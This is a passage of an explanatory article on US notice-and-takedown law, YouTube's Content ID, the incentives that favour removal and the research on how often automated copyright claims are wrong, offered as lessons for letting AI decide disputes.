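# What automated takedown systems teach about letting AI decide disputes

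## How does a takedown system decide a dispute?

Notice and takedown is a procedure for getting material off the internet without going to court. Someone who objects to a video, photograph or link sends a takedown notice to the online service that hosts or points to it, and the service removes the material or blocks access to it. The United States Congress wrote the best-known version into copyright law in the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), and several other countries have since adopted much of it. Online services have settled billions of complaints this way, mostly without a judge and increasingly without a human reading them. That record is relevant to the newer question of how far to let AI systems sort and decide disputes between people.

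The DMCA was a compromise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Copyright holders feared that easy digital copying would spread infringement, and technology companies feared that uncertainty about their liability for what users did would hold back new services. Congress offered the companies a safe harbor, which protects a service from that liability if it follows a set procedure. For hosts, search engines and services that store temporary copies, the procedure includes taking material down when notified of alleged infringement. Companies that only provide internet access have a separate safe harbor with no takedown duty.

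### One video under section 512

Suppose a film critic posts a twelve-minute review on a video site, with ninety seconds of clips from the film, and the studio that owns the film objects. The studio is the claimant and the critic is the target. The critic believes the clips are fair use, the US doctrine that lets people use copyrighted work without permission for purposes such as criticism, news reporting and teaching. A judge would weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the film, the amount taken and the effect on the film's market.

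The studio begins with a notice. Section 512 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code lists what it must contain:

1. the signature of someone authorized to act for the copyright owner;
2. the work that the studio believes the critic infringed;
3. the material to remove, with enough detail for the service to find it;
4. the studio's contact details;
5. a statement that the studio believes in good faith that neither the owner, nor its agent, nor the law authorizes the use;
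6. a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender has authority to act for the owner.

The oath in a takedown notice covers only the sender's authority to act for the copyright owner. A studio that owns the film doesn't risk perjury by being wrong about fair use, because it needs only a good-faith belief that the use is infringing. A claimant who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can owe damages, but that rule doesn't cover honest mistakes. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains that the studio can send a notice without having registered its copyright, though it would have to register before suing over a US work.

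The service must then act "expeditiously" to remove the video. Section 512 sets no specific deadline, and the Copyright Office expects large services to move faster than small ones. If the notice identifies the work, the video and the sender but lacks the other items, the service must promptly try to contact the sender or help in some other way to get a proper notice. Otherwise, the faulty notice can still count as evidence that the service knew of the infringement. The procedure does not require the service to decide whether the video is fair use. Because the safe harbor is optional, the service may ignore a valid notice, but it then loses that protection.

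After removing the video, the service must promptly tell the critic, who can do nothing or send a counter-notice, a formal reply asking for the video back. In the counter-notice, the critic must identify the video and where it appeared, and state under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake or a misidentification. Unlike the studio's oath, this one covers the merits of the dispute. The critic must also give a name, address and telephone number, consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court and agree to accept legal papers from the studio. The service sends the studio a copy of the counter-notice.

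After receiving the counter-notice, the service must wait at least 10 business days and restore the video within 14, unless the studio first reports that it has sued the critic. Even a critic who is right about fair use and answers within the hour loses the video for at least two weeks, which may be most of the time that a review of a new release is useful. If the studio sues, the video stays down and the critic becomes a defendant in federal court. Otherwise, the video returns without anyone having ruled on whether the clips were fair use.

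The outcome at each stage depends on who acted last. The studio's notice prevails unless the critic replies, and the critic's reply prevails unless the studio sues. The notice may also count against the critic's account, because a service that wants the safe harbor must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

### The same video under Content ID

On YouTube the studio may never need to write a notice. Claimants deposit reference files of their works in YouTube's matching system, Content ID, and choose in advance what happens when an upload matches one. If the studio has deposited the film, the software finds the ninety seconds when the critic uploads the review and makes a claim automatically. According to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*, the claimant can choose to block the video, run advertisements on it (sometimes sharing the revenue with the uploader), or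 track its viewing figures.

The settings can differ by country. The studio could earn money from the review in Canada, block it in Germany and only track its viewing statistics in Brazil. Several claimants can also claim different segments of one video, or the same segment in different territories. Monetizing is the most common choice for music. YouTube blocks any vertical video of one to three minutes that has an active claim, even if the claimant chose only to track it. YouTube also gives some claimants a tool for making claims by hand when the software misses a work, and it can withdraw the tool from those who repeatedly enter inaccurate timestamps.

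The critic can accept the claim, cut or mute the claimed part, or dispute it. YouTube tells users that it does not mediate copyright disputes. If the critic disputes without a valid reason, the studio may respond with a formal removal request. A valid request puts a copyright strike on the critic's account, which a Content ID claim alone does not. The formal request also moves the dispute from YouTube's private system into the process under section 512.

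Content ID provides good evidence of whether ninety seconds of footage came from the studio's film, but the critic never denied that it did. The dispute is about whether the critic was allowed to use it. A reference file contains nothing about fair use, or about a license that the studio's marketing department might have emailed to the critic last month. The studio's standing instruction for matching videos settles that question before the critic has made the video.

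### Why this amounts to adjudication

A lawyer could fairly object that neither procedure adjudicates anything, because no one makes findings of fact, the result binds neither party, and both can still go to court. On this view, a takedown resembles a provisional order that a judge issues to keep the situation stable until trial.

A judge who issues a provisional order has at least read the application, and usually expects to hear the other side soon. In a takedown, the service acts on one party's assertion and may never receive the other's. It has still accepted or rejected a claim, and one side bears the loss. If it accepts a studio's claim against a critic, the critic loses an audience or advertising money, and if it refuses, the studio's film stays where the studio does not want it. For most people the result is final, because the first decision stands when the target does not respond.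 *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) drew on confidential surveys and interviews with nearly three dozen services and notice senders, and the services generally described the counter-notice as impractical and little used.

### Five billion requests a year

Fifteen years ago, Google Search handled 250,000 takedown notices in a year. In 2025 it processed more than five billion removal requests, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the 2025 figure counts individual links and a single notice can list many. The 2025 total averages more than 14 million links a day. If a person spent one minute on each link, Google would need over 40,000 full-time reviewers.

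Most of the requests come from a few specialist senders. Link-Busters, which works for large book publishers, reported more than 3.2 billion links in 2025, and the next largest sender, Rivendell, reported about 420 million. Google removed about 54 percent of all reported links. Another 35 percent were not yet in its index, so Google put them on a list that keeps them out of future results. It granted those claims before anyone could have found the pages through a search. About 8 percent repeated earlier requests, and Google reviewed and declined to act on roughly 3 percent. Little is public about how it decides, but TorrentFreak thinks it is safe to assume that software approves most requests unless something is clearly wrong.

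Section 512 does not require search engines, which handle the largest stream of takedowns in the world, to tell the target or honor a counter-notice. Those duties apply only to material that a service stores for one of its own subscribers, and a search engine that drops a link to a stranger's website has no such subscriber.

Not every service works like this. Urban and colleagues sorted the services they studied into three groups. Most were "DMCA Classic" services, which received few notices and still had people read them. "DMCA Auto" services received huge numbers of machine-generated notices and had begun processing them by machine. "DMCA Plus" services had gone beyond the statute, with filters, direct removal powers for trusted claimants or private agreements with rights holders. Content ID belongs in this last group. The sample was too small to establish a trend, but it suggested that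 automated services tend to move into the "Plus" group as volumes grow. Claimants' use of detection software and services' use of processing software reinforced each other, and people gave little or no scrutiny to the vast majority of automated claims. Some smaller services worried that they would be the next to receive a surge of notices and would have to buy systems they could not afford.

### Why removing is the cheap choice

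Services automate because of the volume of claims, but software could refuse claims as fast as it grants them. It grants so many because of how each kind of mistake affects the service.

Let *p* be the chance that a claim is valid. Let *L* be the cost to the service of leaving material up when the claim against it is valid, and *B* the cost to the service of removing material that was lawful. Leaving the material up has an expected cost of *pL*. Removing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Removal is cheaper when

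*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to *p* > *B*/(*B* + *L*).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs:

| *L* compared with *B* | The service removes when the chance of a valid claim is above |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 9.1% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

US copyright law makes *L* large. A court can award statutory damages, which need no proof of financial loss, of $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Most claims never reach a court, so *L* is the award multiplied by the chance of being sued and losing. For illustration, if one in every 150 valid claims left unanswered led to a $150,000 award, *L* would be $1,000.

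*B* is small because Congress, in Section 512, shielded services from any claim based on removing material in good faith, even if the material later proves lawful. For hosted material, a service keeps this protection only if it notifies the user and honors any counter-notice, but doing so costs little. The service also loses some advertising revenue and annoys a user, which together might cost it a dollar. With *L* at $1,000 and *B* at $1, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent, so on average the service saves money by taking down a video even if it thinks the claim is 99.8 percent likely to be wrong.

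The service counts the critic's loss only to the extent that it drives the critic to another site. If the service had to pay for a $500 loss that its mistake caused the critic, the threshold would rise from 0.1 percent to about a third. The pressure toward removal therefore comes from the liability rules, and a more accurate classifier would not eliminate it, because the service would still compare its more precise estimate of *p* with the same 0.1 percent.

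The same arithmetic explains why nobody reviews the claims. If removal is the default, even a perfect review saves the service only the cost of wrongful removals, (1 − *p*)*B*. That is less than a dollar per claim here, and a lawyer's opinion on fair use costs more.

A counter-notice reverses the incentive. A service that restores the video on the statutory timetable takes on no copyright liability for doing so, which brings *L* close to zero for that video. If the service refuses, it loses its protection against the critic's claims, which raises *B*. So the statute contains a correction, but it works only when targets file counter-notices.

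No one has measured *L* or *B* directly, and the model assumes that services only try to minimize their costs, but it fits the record fairly well. Links that Google declines to remove tend to belong to sites such as Wikipedia, IMDb and the *New York Times*, where a claim is very unlikely to be valid and a wrongful removal would be embarrassing. YouTube's monetize option also fits, because a video that stays up with the studio's advertisements on it costs YouTube almost nothing even when the claim is wrong. The model fits the "Classic" services less well because they still read their notices, although reading them takes little work when only a few arrive each week.

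### What *Cox v. Sony* may change

In March 2026 the US Supreme Court lowered *L* in a case against Cox Communications, which sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Lawyers have been arguing since then about how much the ruling lowered it. Sony Music Entertainment and other music companies had hired a firm, MarkMonitor, whose software traces illegal copying to particular internet connections. MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices over roughly two years. Cox sent warnings and suspended some connections, but it closed only 32 accounts for infringement, while closing hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Cox maintained that its warnings had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified in the notices. A jury found Cox liable for willful infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, about $100,000 a work. An appeals court later vacated the award but upheld Cox's contributory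 liability, which is liability for helping others infringe.

On March 25, 2026, all nine justices voted to reverse in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A claimant can prove this only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that the service is tailored to it. A provider is not liable merely because it keeps serving customers it knows are infringing. Sony had argued that this would leave the safe harbor with no purpose. Thomas replied that the safe harbor only creates defenses and does not itself impose liability.

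Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule would make the safe harbor obsolete. She wrote that the rule would let an access provider sell a connection to a company it knew was running a website made up entirely of pirated work. Cox's lawyer had conceded at oral argument that the safe harbor would do nothing from then on. Mass Law Blog extended her point to the whole takedown system, arguing that the Court had removed the threat that made services comply.

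Much of the disagreement fades once one separates access providers from hosts. An access provider like Cox now faces little threat of liability, so it has little reason to disconnect anyone. But access providers never had to run notice and takedown, because they hold nothing to take down. A host stores a copy on its own servers, so a court might treat it as the direct infringer. It can also be vicariously liable if it profits from infringement it could have stopped. Neither kind of liability requires knowledge or intent, and the safe harbor protects against both. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, therefore expects hosts to keep their takedown procedures.

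Practicing lawyers mostly agree about hosts but differ on how much risk remains. In Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026), Suzanne Hengl of the law firm Baker Botts denied that the decision lets platforms ignore notices, noting that Justice Thomas had detailed Cox's efforts to enforce its rules. Justin Hughes, a law professor at Loyola Marymount University, thought the burden on copyright owners had risen substantially but called vicarious liability a danger for sites that draw users with infringing material. Jeffrey Wakolbinger, a lawyer at Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, added that, damages aside, large platforms do not want a reputation for piracy.

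Early rulings have gone against services that ignored takedown notices. Six days after *Cox*, a federal court in California let a photographer's case against Twitter proceed. The photographer had sent more than 100 notices and alleged that Twitter did nothing. The court distinguished Cox, which had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) treats the ruling as provisional, since the judge had to assume that the allegations were true. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's wording. Ochoa notes that, read literally, that wording means a service that knows of specific infringing files does not induce infringement unless it takes steps to promote it.

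In April 2026 Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian hosting company that had advertised "DMCA Ignored" servers, cited *Cox* in asking a federal court in Seattle to lift a $42 million judgment against it. The judge later refused. Van der Sar's *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment* reports that the judge found *Cox* did not change the law on vicarious liability, which was enough on its own to support the judgment. The company had never appeared in the original case to defend itself, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a contested case would go.

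The threshold formula suggests that hosts will change little even if the optimists about *Cox* are partly wrong. With *L* starting at 1,000 times *B*, the threshold would rise from 0.1 percent to 1 percent if the decision cut a host's exposure by 90 percent. If it cut exposure by 99 percent, the host would still remove material whenever the claim had more than a 9 percent chance of being valid. Exposure would have to fall a thousandfold for the host to treat the two sides alike.

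The Congressional Research Service sets out several options for Congress. Congress could restore the old exposure to liability by writing a contributory liability standard into the Copyright Act, or it could make some of the safe harbor's conditions mandatory. Ochoa expects copyright owners to ask for legislation but doubts that Congress can agree on a bill that satisfies the main interest groups.

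## How often are takedown claims wrong?

If hosts grant nearly every claim they receive, the number of wrongful removals depends mostly on how many claims are wrong, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. Unlike a trial, which leaves a record of both sides' evidence and a reasoned decision, a takedown leaves only a notice, which most services keep private.

Most of what researchers know about mistaken claims comes from Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices formerly called Chilling Effects. A few companies, mainly Google, voluntarily send it copies. A researcher can look up the work named in a notice, follow the link to the disputed material and judge whether the complaint makes sense. Researchers can spot a notice aimed at the wrong film this way, but they can't see a license that the parties agreed in private. Search Engine Journal also points out that a notice's presence in the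 archive doesn't prove that the request was valid or that a platform acted on it.

### Reading the notices by hand

Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter published the first study of this kind in 2006. They read all 876 notices that the archive had received between January 2002 and August 2005, when people still wrote most notices one at a time. In a later summary, Urban and colleagues wrote that nearly 10 percent of the notices lacked something the statute requires. Another 31 percent raised serious doubts about the copyright claim itself, for example because the target had a plausible fair use defense or because copyright barely protected the work.

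Other accounts give a different total. *Copyrighting Copywrongs* (Seng, 2021) says the 2006 study found flaws of one sort or the other in 37 percent of notices, and Google used the same figure when New Zealand was consulting on its copyright rules. Freezenet's *EFF and Study Authors Refute PFFs 'Junk Science' Claims* quotes a critic named Sydnor, of the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a Washington think tank, who called the claim "nonsense." Sydnor complained that the study could find fault with a notice even when the target was plainly infringing. Urban answered that the study had been open about its limits and cautious in its coding. Sydnor's complaint describes the categories fairly, because a notice can omit a required detail and still point to a pirated film. It is weaker as an objection to the study, which set out to measure the quality of notices, not whether their targets had infringed.

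By 2013 the archive was filling up with notices written by software. Between May and October of that year it received 288,675 notices containing 108,331,663 requests, most of them to remove a single link. Urban and colleagues drew 1,826 requests at random. For each one, a law student at Berkeley compared the work named in the request with whatever was at the link and recorded anything that cast doubt on the request. The students followed a detailed handbook, the researchers spot-checked the results, and the group met regularly to settle problems.

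When the students were unsure, they sided with the sender. In 26 percent of cases they could not examine the material, usually because it had already disappeared, and they assumed the request was justified. They accepted almost any description of the copyrighted work, however vague. They also did not count a missing copyright owner's name against a request, although 36.8 percent of requests lacked one.

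| What the students found | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| At least one question about validity | 28.4% |
| Missing or unclear statutory information | 15.4% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% |
| Linked material did not match the named work | 4.2% |
| Complaint about something other than copyright | 2.3% |

The shares overlap because one request can have several faults. Most requests in the biggest group did not make clear what the sender wanted removed. In 10.6 percent of the sample, the students had trouble finding the item, typically because the link led to a page of search results listing many different things. One request on Microsoft's behalf linked to the 397th page of a site's search results. The page listed no Microsoft products, but it did list an episode of the television series *Lost* called "There's No Place Like Home," apparently because the search terms included "home."

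Common words also explain many of the mismatches. BPI, the British record industry's trade association, asked Google to remove a film called *The House of Usher* to protect the singer Usher. A firm protecting HBO's series *Girls* reported an episode of *New Girl*. Other mismatches are harder to explain. In one request, Paramount's agent identified a copy of *Anchorman* as *An Officer and a Gentleman*.

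Urban and colleagues also found companies still sending notices about four large file-sharing sites long after the sites had closed in 2012. MarkMonitor, the firm whose notices led to the *Cox* case, and its DtecNet service together sent 57,555 of these requests. A request to remove a dead link harms nobody directly, but it shows that the sender wasn't checking whether its target still existed.

### "Questionable" is not "invalid"

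The 28.4 percent figure is the share of requests that Urban and colleagues' students found reason to doubt, though newspapers and lobbyists have often read it as an error rate. Some of those doubts would have disappeared if anyone had asked the sender a question. Urban and colleagues wrote that the requests "cannot be described as categorically invalid without further investigation," and that about 30 million requests in the full set would benefit from human review.

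The share of requests that are questionable depends on which doubts a reader takes seriously. If every possible fair use had failed in court, at least 21.1 percent of the requests would still be questionable. If every gap in the statutory information were also harmless, at least 5.7 percent would remain. The 4.2 percent is the most secure result because those requests confused different works, such as *New Girl* and *Girls*, and further inquiry could not change that.

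The estimate that 4.2 percent of requests targeted the wrong work rests on about 77 requests. Urban and colleagues scaled it up to some 4.5 million wrong-work requests in six months, with a range of 2 to 7 million. They got that range by applying one margin of error, 2.29 percentage points, to every figure in the study, but this is the margin for a share near 50 percent. For a share of 4.2 percent, the standard formula gives about 0.9 points, which narrows the range to roughly 3.6 to 5.5 million. The 4.2 percent figure could also be too low, because the students reviewing the requests could hardly spot a mismatch when they couldn't see the material. If the pages that had vanished contained mismatches as often as the surviving ones, the rate would be nearly 6 percent, although the vanished pages may well be the ones that senders reported correctly.

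A mistaken notice can also lead to a defensible removal. More than two-thirds of the requests pointed to torrent or file-search sites, where a file of *The House of Usher* was probably an illegal copy too. BPI had no right to have it removed, but the film's owner did. A notice can also be complete and name the right work but still be wrong because the uploader had permission, and a student reading it would have passed it.

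### One woman and half the image requests

Google Image Search receives far fewer complaints than the main search engine, and they come from different people. Urban and colleagues also sampled 1,732 of the 33,409 requests that Image Search received in the same six months. Most came from individuals and small businesses, and hardly any from professional agents. They often targeted social media posts, blogs and personal websites. The students who reviewed the sample questioned the validity of 70.2 percent of the requests.

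One person, given the pseudonym Ella Miller, sent 52.9 percent of the requests in the sample. Miller, writing from Sweden, was in a dispute over modeling photographs taken of her, and she used the copyright form to object to forum threads and blog posts that she considered defamatory or threatening. Her complaints may have been sympathetic, but none concerned copyright. Without hers, the share of questionable requests falls to 36.8 percent.

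Both figures are correct. In 2013, 70 percent of Image Search requests were doubtful when Miller's are counted. The lower figure is a better guide to other complainants' mistakes, although it too depends on a few people, since six other senders accounted for over half of the remaining requests.

Among those remaining requests, 15.1 percent raised subject-matter problems. Some came from people who wanted pictures of themselves removed for privacy, and others involved simple product photographs, often in disputes between competing shops. A French theme park asked Google to remove an image because it no longer suited the park's branding. Another 11.6 percent targeted possible fair uses, more than half of them on news sites. In 6.1 percent, the sender appeared in the photograph, but the copyright normally belongs to whoever took it.

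Google removed 58.8 percent of the links in this sample. Even if it granted every request that raised no question, it must have granted at least about 41 percent of the questionable ones. So Google's review caught some bad requests but let many through. *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016), from Stanford's WILMap, a project that tracks liability rules for online services around the world, suggests treating the Image Search data as a crude stand-in for the notices small services receive. If that holds, services whose staff still read their notices may face a higher share of doubtful claims than the large automated services do.

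### What critics said about the 2016 study

Google funded part of the research through a gift to the American Assembly, the Columbia University institute where Joe Karaganis worked, and the Sloan Foundation funded another part. Urban and colleagues stated that neither funder directed the work or saw it before publication. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* said the recommendations closely matched Google's existing position, and predicted that Google would use the study in lobbying, as copyright industries do with research they fund. The funding is a good reason to check the coding. The researchers share their coded data on request, but many of the links have since died, so nobody could now redo all of the coding.

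A second complaint, from Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, is that press reports said almost 30 percent of *all* piracy takedown requests were problematic, when the study covered only notices in Lumen. That is a fair criticism of the press reports. Urban and colleagues had given the same warning, since Google received 99.4 percent of the notices in their data and the data included nothing from YouTube.

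The sample may not make senders look worse than they are. More than 95 percent of the requests came through a Google program for trusted senders, which admits companies with a record of accurate notices. The Image Search requests came from outside that program and were less accurate. Google also withheld duplicate requests and some of the requests it had rejected, so the archive lacked some of the worst ones.

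Madigan and Hartline (2016) made the sharpest attack in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, placing the study among "overblown reports that offer incomplete data." They argued that the only problems with most of the questionable requests were statutory gaps or possible fair use, and that Google complied with 97.5 percent of requests anyway. They are right about the breakdown, so 28.4 percent should not be quoted as the share of false claims. Urban and colleagues agreed that they could not fully analyze fair use and said that the merit of the possible defenses would vary. They flagged a request when something about the material, such as its being a remix or an educational use, favored the defense.

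The argument from Google's compliance rate is much weaker. A service with a removal threshold near 0.1 percent will comply with almost every notice, valid or not, so its compliance is weak evidence that the claims are valid. Other services complied far less often. Seng reports that Twitter removed material in response to 61.8 percent of requests in the second half of 2013, and some small services that read their notices by hand have published rejection rates above 50 percent. These services received different kinds of notices, so the gap doesn't measure strictness alone, but it is too wide for Google's rate to prove that the notices were sound.

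The study's age is now a bigger limitation than any of these. It covers 2013, when Lumen was receiving requests at a rate of about 217 million a year. Google alone now handles more than five billion a year. Applying the study's 4.2 percent rate to that total would give over 200 million requests a year that target the wrong work, but this is a guess, because the senders have changed. Link-Busters, by far the largest sender today, was a minor one in 2013.

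### Checking three million notices with software

Reading notices by hand limits a study to a few thousand. Seng instead wrote software to parse more than three million notices, containing over 80 million complaints, that Google received between 2011 and 2015. The software checked whether each notice had the parts the statute requires. Almost all had a signature and the necessary sworn statements. At least 5.5 percent did not describe the copyrighted work. At least 9.8 percent had an empty list of links, named the wrong site or gave links that no longer worked.

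These figures count notices, while Urban and colleagues counted requests. In Seng's data, the average notice carried about 30 requests in 2011 and about 430 in 2015. One faulty notice might contain a single bad link or hundreds, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared directly. The software also could not tell whether a video was a parody or whether a sender owned the song. But it covered several years of notices and found the same formal faults that Urban and colleagues found in a sample. Those faults persisted after senders automated.

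Researchers disagree about whether automation made notices more accurate overall. In a 2021 review of the research for CREATe, a British copyright research center, Erickson and Kretschmer concluded that accuracy appeared to have improved after Google introduced structured web forms and its trusted-sender program. Urban and colleagues found that forms had nearly eliminated missing signatures and contact details, which are required fields, but that problems with identifying the work or the material had become more common than in 2006. A form can require a link, but the sender can still paste in the wrong one. Newer tools have not always brought stricter checks. Kunal Anand is chief executive of Takedowns AI, a company that hunts for pirated OnlyFans material. In an interview with the news site 404 Media, he described what Pixel Envy's *Automated Copyright Takedown Requests Are the Bane of the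 Civilized Web* calls "a loose approach to validating takedown requests."

There is less evidence from outside the United States. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren studied notices concerning Israel and found, according to Erickson and Kretschmer, that a single entity had sent 65 percent of their sample. As with Ella Miller, an error rate drawn from such a sample is largely the error rate of one sender, so the national figure could change quickly if that sender adopted better software or stopped sending notices.

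### Tests where the answer is known

Archive studies can also find notices that should not have been sent, but they miss infringing material that nobody reported, because it leaves no notice. In its list of studies on wrongful removal, Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) hoped for more data from copyright owners and others harmed by online material, partly to show how often services fail to remove what the law says they should.

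A researcher who creates the test material knows the right answer in advance and can measure mistakes in both directions. Christian Ahlert and colleagues tried a simple version in 2004. They set up web pages that infringed nothing and sent complaints to the companies hosting them, which took down nearly all the pages. The test showed that hosts checked complaints poorly, but it could not measure how often genuine senders make mistakes, because the researchers had written the false complaints themselves.

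In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert applied the idea to Content ID on a much larger scale. They uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode, so Content ID checked them but the public couldn't see them. The videos used different types of copyrighted work, and the researchers knew which videos the system should claim. According to their 2025 abstract, Content ID flagged 45 percent of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45 percent of those it should have flagged.

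The first of these numbers invites a misreading. It does not mean that 45 percent of Content ID's claims are wrong. It is the share of innocent test videos that the system claimed, and the share of claims that are wrong depends as well on how many uploads are innocent. With the two rates from the test, the arithmetic gives:

| Share of uploads that deserve a claim | Share of claims that are wrong |
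|---|---|
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 8% |

None of these rows gives a rate for YouTube as a whole. The 45 percent rate cannot apply to uploads in general, because an ordinary birthday video with no music will almost never match anything. It applies to the kind of material the researchers chose, and the abstract does not give the mix. Content ID makes more than 950 million claims a year, and we can't tell from the test how many of those are mistaken.

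In the test, Content ID flagged 55 percent of the videos that deserved a flag and 45 percent of those that did not, so a flag was only about 1.2 times as likely on a deserving video. For this material, a claim was weak evidence that the claimant was entitled to make it. Yet Bechtold and colleagues describe the matching technology as advanced and attribute the imbalances mainly to YouTube's policies on who gets access to the system.

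### Matching errors and entitlement errors

A system can match works accurately and still make unreliable claims, because a claim can be wrong in two ways. In a matching error, the system mistakes one work for another, as BPI's software did with Usher. In an entitlement error, it recognizes the work correctly but is wrong about who has which rights in it.

Bechtold and colleagues found that copyright trolls were driving the unjustified flags. A troll here is someone who collects money on works they have no right to claim. For example, anyone may upload a recording so old that its copyright has expired everywhere. But if a troll deposits the same recording with YouTube as its own reference file, Content ID will correctly match the next upload to that file and make a claim on behalf of the troll, who doesn't own the recording.

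Copyright lasts longer in some countries than in others, so a recording can be out of copyright in one country and protected in another. Bechtold and colleagues found that Content ID also does not account for these differences. Claimants choose the country settings for their claims, but this doesn't solve the problem, because they can choose a country whose law doesn't support the claim.

Content ID can also miss a video because the song's owner has no access to the system, rather than because someone confused two songs or misjudged who owns them. A troll may have access when the rightful owner does not. The major record labels use the system more effectively than independent ones, according to Bechtold and colleagues, and YouTube enforces their copyrights more thoroughly as a result. When someone uploads a song from a small label without access, the software may have no reference file to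 compare it with.

The hand-coded studies found both types of error, in different proportions. *Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017), the peer-reviewed version of the 2016 research, reports that the problems with automated notices were mostly in identifying works, while the problems with small senders' notices were mostly in the underlying claim. Miller could identify the forum threads she objected to, but she had no copyright in what other people had written there.

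Possible fair use belongs with the entitlement errors, as in the film critic's dispute with the studio. Erickson and Kretschmer followed 1,839 music video parodies uploaded in 2012 and found that 40.8 percent were gone within four years. They attributed 32.9 percent of takedowns to copyright notices. They thought many of the videos should have qualified for a copyright exception, but did not find that each removal was unlawful. A parody is supposed to resemble its original, so better matching would flag more parodies, lawful or not.

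Researchers find matching errors far more easily than entitlement errors. Anyone can spot a mismatch by comparing the named work with the linked file, but ownership depends on contracts, dates and sometimes the law of several countries. The students who coded the Image Search requests questioned ownership only when the sender appeared in the photograph, so they could not have noticed a stranger claiming someone else's landscape photograph. Their 6.1 percent is therefore closer to a count of visible ownership problems than an estimate of all of them.

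An entitlement error is even harder to detect when the claimant has chosen to monetize the video, because the video stays online and the advertising money goes to the wrong person. *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, by Grosse Ruse-Khan, argues that most of the debate about automated enforcement has been about blocking, and focuses instead on monetization, with Content ID as the main example. Counting removals would miss these cases, and counting disputes would find only the ones that uploaders noticed and contested.

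### itch.io and the size of a mistake

Accuracy studies usually count each wrong claim as one mistake, however much damage it does. In December 2024, a complaint about one page took down all of itch.io, a marketplace for independent video games. Techdirt's *IP Slapstick* relays an account by the site's founder, Leaf Corcoran. A user had made a fan page, with screenshots and links to the official site, for *Funko Fusion*, a game based on the toy company Funko's figures. Itch.io's hosting company and its domain registrar, the company that registers its web address, then both received reports of "fraud and phishing."

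Corcoran traced the reports to BrandShield, a brand-protection service that Funko used. In posts that Aftermath reproduced, itch.io mocked BrandShield's software as "AI Powered". Itch.io said it had taken the page down as soon as it received the notice, because such things were not worth fighting. The registrar, iwantmyname, disabled the whole domain anyway. Itch.io suspected that nobody had read its confirmation that the page was gone, and that an automated system had then disabled the domain. The site was back on December 9.

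Who was at fault is still in dispute. Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline* reports that both companies blamed the registrar, while Corcoran blamed BrandShield. Both accounts could be partly right. A hosting company can delete a single page, but a registrar controls only the site's address, so its one strong measure is to switch off everything at that address. A complaint to a registrar about one page therefore puts the whole site at risk, and the site goes offline if the registrar acts on the complaint automatically.

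Because the complaint alleged fraud, it also fell outside the copyright procedure. Under Section 512, itch.io could not send a counter-notice, and the registrar had no deadline for restoring the site. Urban and colleagues' students would have recorded a complaint like this one as a single request about the wrong subject, in the same category as a misdirected trademark complaint.

### What each study counted

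The studies differ in what they counted and in how they decided that something was wrong, so their percentages cannot be averaged.

| Study | What it counted | What the figure can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban and Quilter (2006) | 876 archived notices from 2002–2005, read by hand; nearly 10% had statutory faults and another 31% had doubtful claims | The quality of notices when people wrote most of them | The quality of automated notices |
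| Urban and colleagues, main sample | 1,826 of 108 million requests from 2013, read by hand; 28.4% questionable, 4.2% aimed at the wrong work | How many requests needed a human reader, and a cautious estimate of plain mismatches | How many removals were unlawful, or the rate at services other than Google |
| Urban and colleagues, Image Search | 1,732 of 33,409 requests, read by hand; 70.2% questionable, or 36.8% without one sender | The kinds of mistakes that individuals and small businesses make | A stable rate, since seven senders supplied over three-quarters of the requests |
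| Seng | More than 3 million notices from 2011–2015, parsed by software; at least 5.5% lacked a description of the work, and at least 9.8% had empty, wrong or dead targets | Formal faults across nearly all of Google's archived notices | Fair use, or whether the sender owned the work |
| Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren, in Erickson and Kretschmer's summary | Notices concerning Israel; 65% came from one entity | How far one sender can dominate a national sample | How often senders in general are wrong |
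| Ahlert and colleagues (2004), in the same summary | Test complaints about lawful web pages; hosts removed nearly all the pages | How little hosts checked | How often genuine senders complain wrongly |
| Bechtold and colleagues | Several thousand test uploads to YouTube; 45% of innocent videos flagged, 45% of infringing ones missed | Errors in both directions, measured against known answers | The share of all Content ID claims that are wrong |

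## Does a low rate of appeal mean the decisions are right?

Bechtold and colleagues could measure Content ID's mistakes because they made the test videos themselves. For other videos, the main public evidence is how often uploaders object to a claim and what happens when they do. YouTube began publishing those figures in December 2021. Uploaders object to very few claims, but most who object win, so people have drawn opposite conclusions from the same figures.

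### What happens to a disputed claim

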